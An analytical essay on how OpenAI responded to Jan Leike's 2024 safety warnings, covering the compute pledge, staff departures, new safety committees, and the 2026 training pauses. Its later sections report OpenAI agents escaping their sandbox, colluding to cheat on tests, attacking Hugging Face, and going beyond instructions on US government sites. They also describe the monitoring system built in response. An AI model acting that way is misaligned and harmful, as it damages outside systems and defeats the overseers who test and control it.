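Brockman may have meant only that AGI is the purpose that holds OpenAI together, which is a fair description of a mission. But under the contract he mentioned, an earlier agreement with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. Somebody would therefore have had to decide whether a system qualified, which a spiritual concept doesn't require. OpenAI did delay Astra for extra safety testing, but that was because the model might reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which staff can apply whether or not they feel the AGI.

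## Whether OpenAI changed as Leike asked

Outsiders cannot easily measure a company's culture, but Leike's complaints point to changes that are easier to observe. OpenAI could give safety researchers more computing power, keep more people working on safety, and hold back a product or training run that it could not yet make safe. When OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Leike praised it on X, including its promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. Brockman and Altman cited the same framework when they answered his thread, so it is fair to hold the company to it.

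The evidence from the first two years mostly shows OpenAI moving away from what Leike wanted. In the summer of 2026, after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began doing several of the things he had asked for.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. "Secured to date" limits the promise to the computing power OpenAI had, or had contracted for, that month, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI also didn't reserve the compute for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and their work could presumably count. Leike was still pleased with the promise, and wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small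 amount," as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the July 2023 total. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter, and could ask for extra "flex" capacity between resets. Senior managers routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth every year, or 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

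Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported the size of the shortfall in a New Yorker article about Altman, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Murati, and by this account she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

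These figures aren't directly comparable with the pledge, which was a share of OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023. Spread evenly over four years, the pledge comes to 5% of that total each year. If OpenAI's computing power had since grown two and a half times, 2% of the new total would equal 5% of the old one. For 1% to equal it, computing power would have to have grown fivefold. So bad as these figures look, on a generous reading OpenAI might not have been hopelessly behind schedule.

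It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI was keeping such a schedule, though. Managers who were would have told the team what it was and had little reason to call the commitment unrealistic. Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some of them may also have spoken to Farrow and Marantz. Leike, however, complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI could have answered with a figure, but it did not respond to Kahn.

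Most of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. But one said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, could not get OpenAI to honour the promise.

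### Who left, and what OpenAI set up

Leike announced on 28 May 2024, eleven days after the thread, that he was joining Anthropic to continue the "superalignment mission". OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee the same day. The committee, which included Altman, would make recommendations on critical decisions across all OpenAI's projects.

More researchers left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of future AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included John Schulman, another co-founder, and Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research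 about AGI's risks.

Kokotajlo's count is an informed estimate by a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier. It leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products, and he acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". That may be fair about its 2024 products, but Kokotajlo was talking about systems OpenAI had not built yet.

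On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators. Leike's appeal had made no such specific demands. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, which suggests they did not feel safe criticizing the company openly.

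They had some reason to be careful. Kahn reports that until that May, OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

OpenAI continued to lose staff. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left that November after four years. On 27 January 2025 he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He thought no lab had solved alignment, and that a lab that wanted to be responsible would still face rivals willing to cut corners. OpenAI had also created a Mission Alignment team under Achiam in September 2024, which lasted until February 2026.

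But OpenAI had also given one of its safety bodies the power to delay a release. In September 2024 it made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, without Altman. The chair was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board the month before. The Superalignment team could ask for chips and publish papers, but it never had the formal power to stop a launch. So a list of closed teams makes OpenAI look worse than it was. OpenAI mainly lost long-range research, which Leike had been hired to do and which takes longest to rebuild.

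By early 2026, some people at OpenAI seemed to have forgotten what that work was for. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview the company's researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "What do you mean by 'existential safety'?" and added that it was not "a thing". One representative's confusion is weak evidence about the research itself, but OpenAI had warned of human extinction in the second paragraph of its 2023 announcement of the Superalignment team.

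### Two pauses in three months

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began when an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was training it. The agent worked with others to try to cheat on its tests, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. OpenAI had not noticed the escape. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity.

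On 18 August, OpenAI explained what it was doing about both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks, often with access to tools, and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested smaller ones. Many other Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

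OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and only some of the work had no restart date, so Harrison Dupré's phrase "indefinite training halt" goes too far. But the slowdown was substantial. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety.

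Much of the August plan matched what Leike had asked for, with OpenAI promising more work on security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment. The company admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system continuously checks a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

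Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. This percentage is unrelated to the one in the 2023 pledge, which was for research. But OpenAI was now willing to use a lot of compute for safety and to let safety researchers go first, whereas in 2024 Leike's team had struggled to get its requests approved.

In its defence, OpenAI also said it believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If so, OpenAI had protected the models it was selling better than the more capable ones it was still developing. Leike had wanted the company to prepare for each new generation of models before it arrived, and in this case it had not done so.

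OpenAI did accept a delay for the sake of caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading lab had slowed one of its own models over cybersecurity. In February, according to the same story, Anthropic, where Leike had gone, weakened its own commitment to pause. OpenAI's delay was short, though. Astra was on sale within five weeks of the August warning, with limits on who could use its strongest hacking abilities.

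Agents then escaped again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades made after the first attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training its latest models on about 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI, believed that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The department said it had found no sign that its website or databases were affected, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information.

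OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The White House was not forcing it to pause, and President Trump told reporters that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes". However, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, describes members of Congress pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI therefore had some political reason to act before lawmakers did.

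In August, OpenAI partly kept the promise Leike had praised in 2023. It slowed work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, before anyone had used it in an attack. OpenAI's conduct in the July and September incidents is harder to defend. The safeguards had already fallen behind by the time the agents got out, and OpenAI stopped only afterwards.

### The call for limits on superintelligence

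By 11 September, Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 30 November, he and Brockman went further, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

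By 2026, OpenAI's two most powerful executives had written that the company would sooner go without superintelligence than create it "in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Sutskever had made much the same commitment about a deceptive AGI when he burned the effigy in 2022.

They left out most of what would make it binding. Constantin points out that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. As a shared measure they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which labs can easily calculate and compare. But the runs OpenAI paused in August used reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting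 text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore miss the models that had worried OpenAI most.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Leike might not object, since the "safety-first" company he wanted would have kept building too. But he might ask what OpenAI will do if its rivals refuse to sign. The company argues that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and it says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". That is probably true, but it is unclear how many more pauses OpenAI would accept on its own.

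### Could the staff have done it?

People who think OpenAI ignored Leike can point to the refused compute, the departures, and an escape that the company failed to notice two years after he warned that it was unprepared. They can also point out that he complained to OpenAI's leaders in private about a year before he did so in public. Farrow and Marantz report that after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Leike emailed board members that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

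OpenAI's defenders would answer that the company disagreed with Leike about method. Brockman and Altman had trusted testing in 2024, and two years later testing revealed the danger in Astra. A framework from 2023 set out how the company should respond. Theoretical work on superintelligence would probably not have fixed a leaky sandbox. This is a good argument against treating the Superalignment team as the only measure of safety. It is a weaker answer to Leike's thread, in which he explicitly asked for security and monitoring.

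Another objection is that Leike appealed to the wrong people. McGrew and Murati decided who got chips, and Altman had just survived the board's attempt to remove him. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and the incentives inside an AI company shape which views count as reasonable, so it was no surprise when companies concluded that their winning the race would be good for humanity. Earlier in 2026, when staff objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Altman told them they did not get to "weigh in" on military operations.

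Yet OpenAI's staff had changed their leaders' minds before. Around 2017 executives discussed getting world powers to bid against one another for the company's technology, according to Farrow and Marantz, though Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning it. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. The same threat brought Altman back in November 2023. Both times, employees threatened to quit as a group while they still worked there. The safety researchers of 2024 left one at a time, and each departure made those who remained a smaller minority. Leike's resignation did so too, even as he urged his former colleagues to take up the cause. The staff could probably have won more compute for safety if enough of them had demanded it at once, but by then many of the likeliest organisers had gone.

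### What the thread itself did

OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. It did not cite Leike's thread. The timing supports the company's explanation. If the thread had changed the culture, the effects should have appeared in 2024, when staff had just read it, but safety researchers kept leaving. OpenAI changed its research systems within weeks of the attack.

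No employee seems to have said publicly that the thread changed how they worked. Roon's endorsement of the last post came closest. Such influence is hard to see from outside, since an engineer who took the thread to heart in 2024 may have argued for stricter monitoring in 2026 without mentioning Leike. Siddiqui lists employee resignations and warnings from former researchers among the pressures behind Altman's talk of a joint pause. But those resignations and warnings date from 2026 and came alongside disclosures about agents escaping their sandboxes.

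The Safety and Security Committee is the most likely direct result of Leike's thread. OpenAI announced it eleven days later, when the company badly needed to show that someone was in charge of safety, though it may have been planning the committee anyway. The thread also gave journalists a specific claim to check, and Kahn published his investigation of the 20% pledge four days after the thread.

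Its effect on the slogan was even smaller. Farrow and Marantz write that Sutskever had used "Feel the AGI" to caution his colleagues, but that after Altman's return in November 2023 it became a cheerful slogan about a future of abundance. Leike tried to restore the warning six months after that return. Nearly two years later, in the winter before their article appeared, Farrow and Marantz visited OpenAI's headquarters and saw the phrase, with its cheerful meaning, on plaques, brochures and merchandise.
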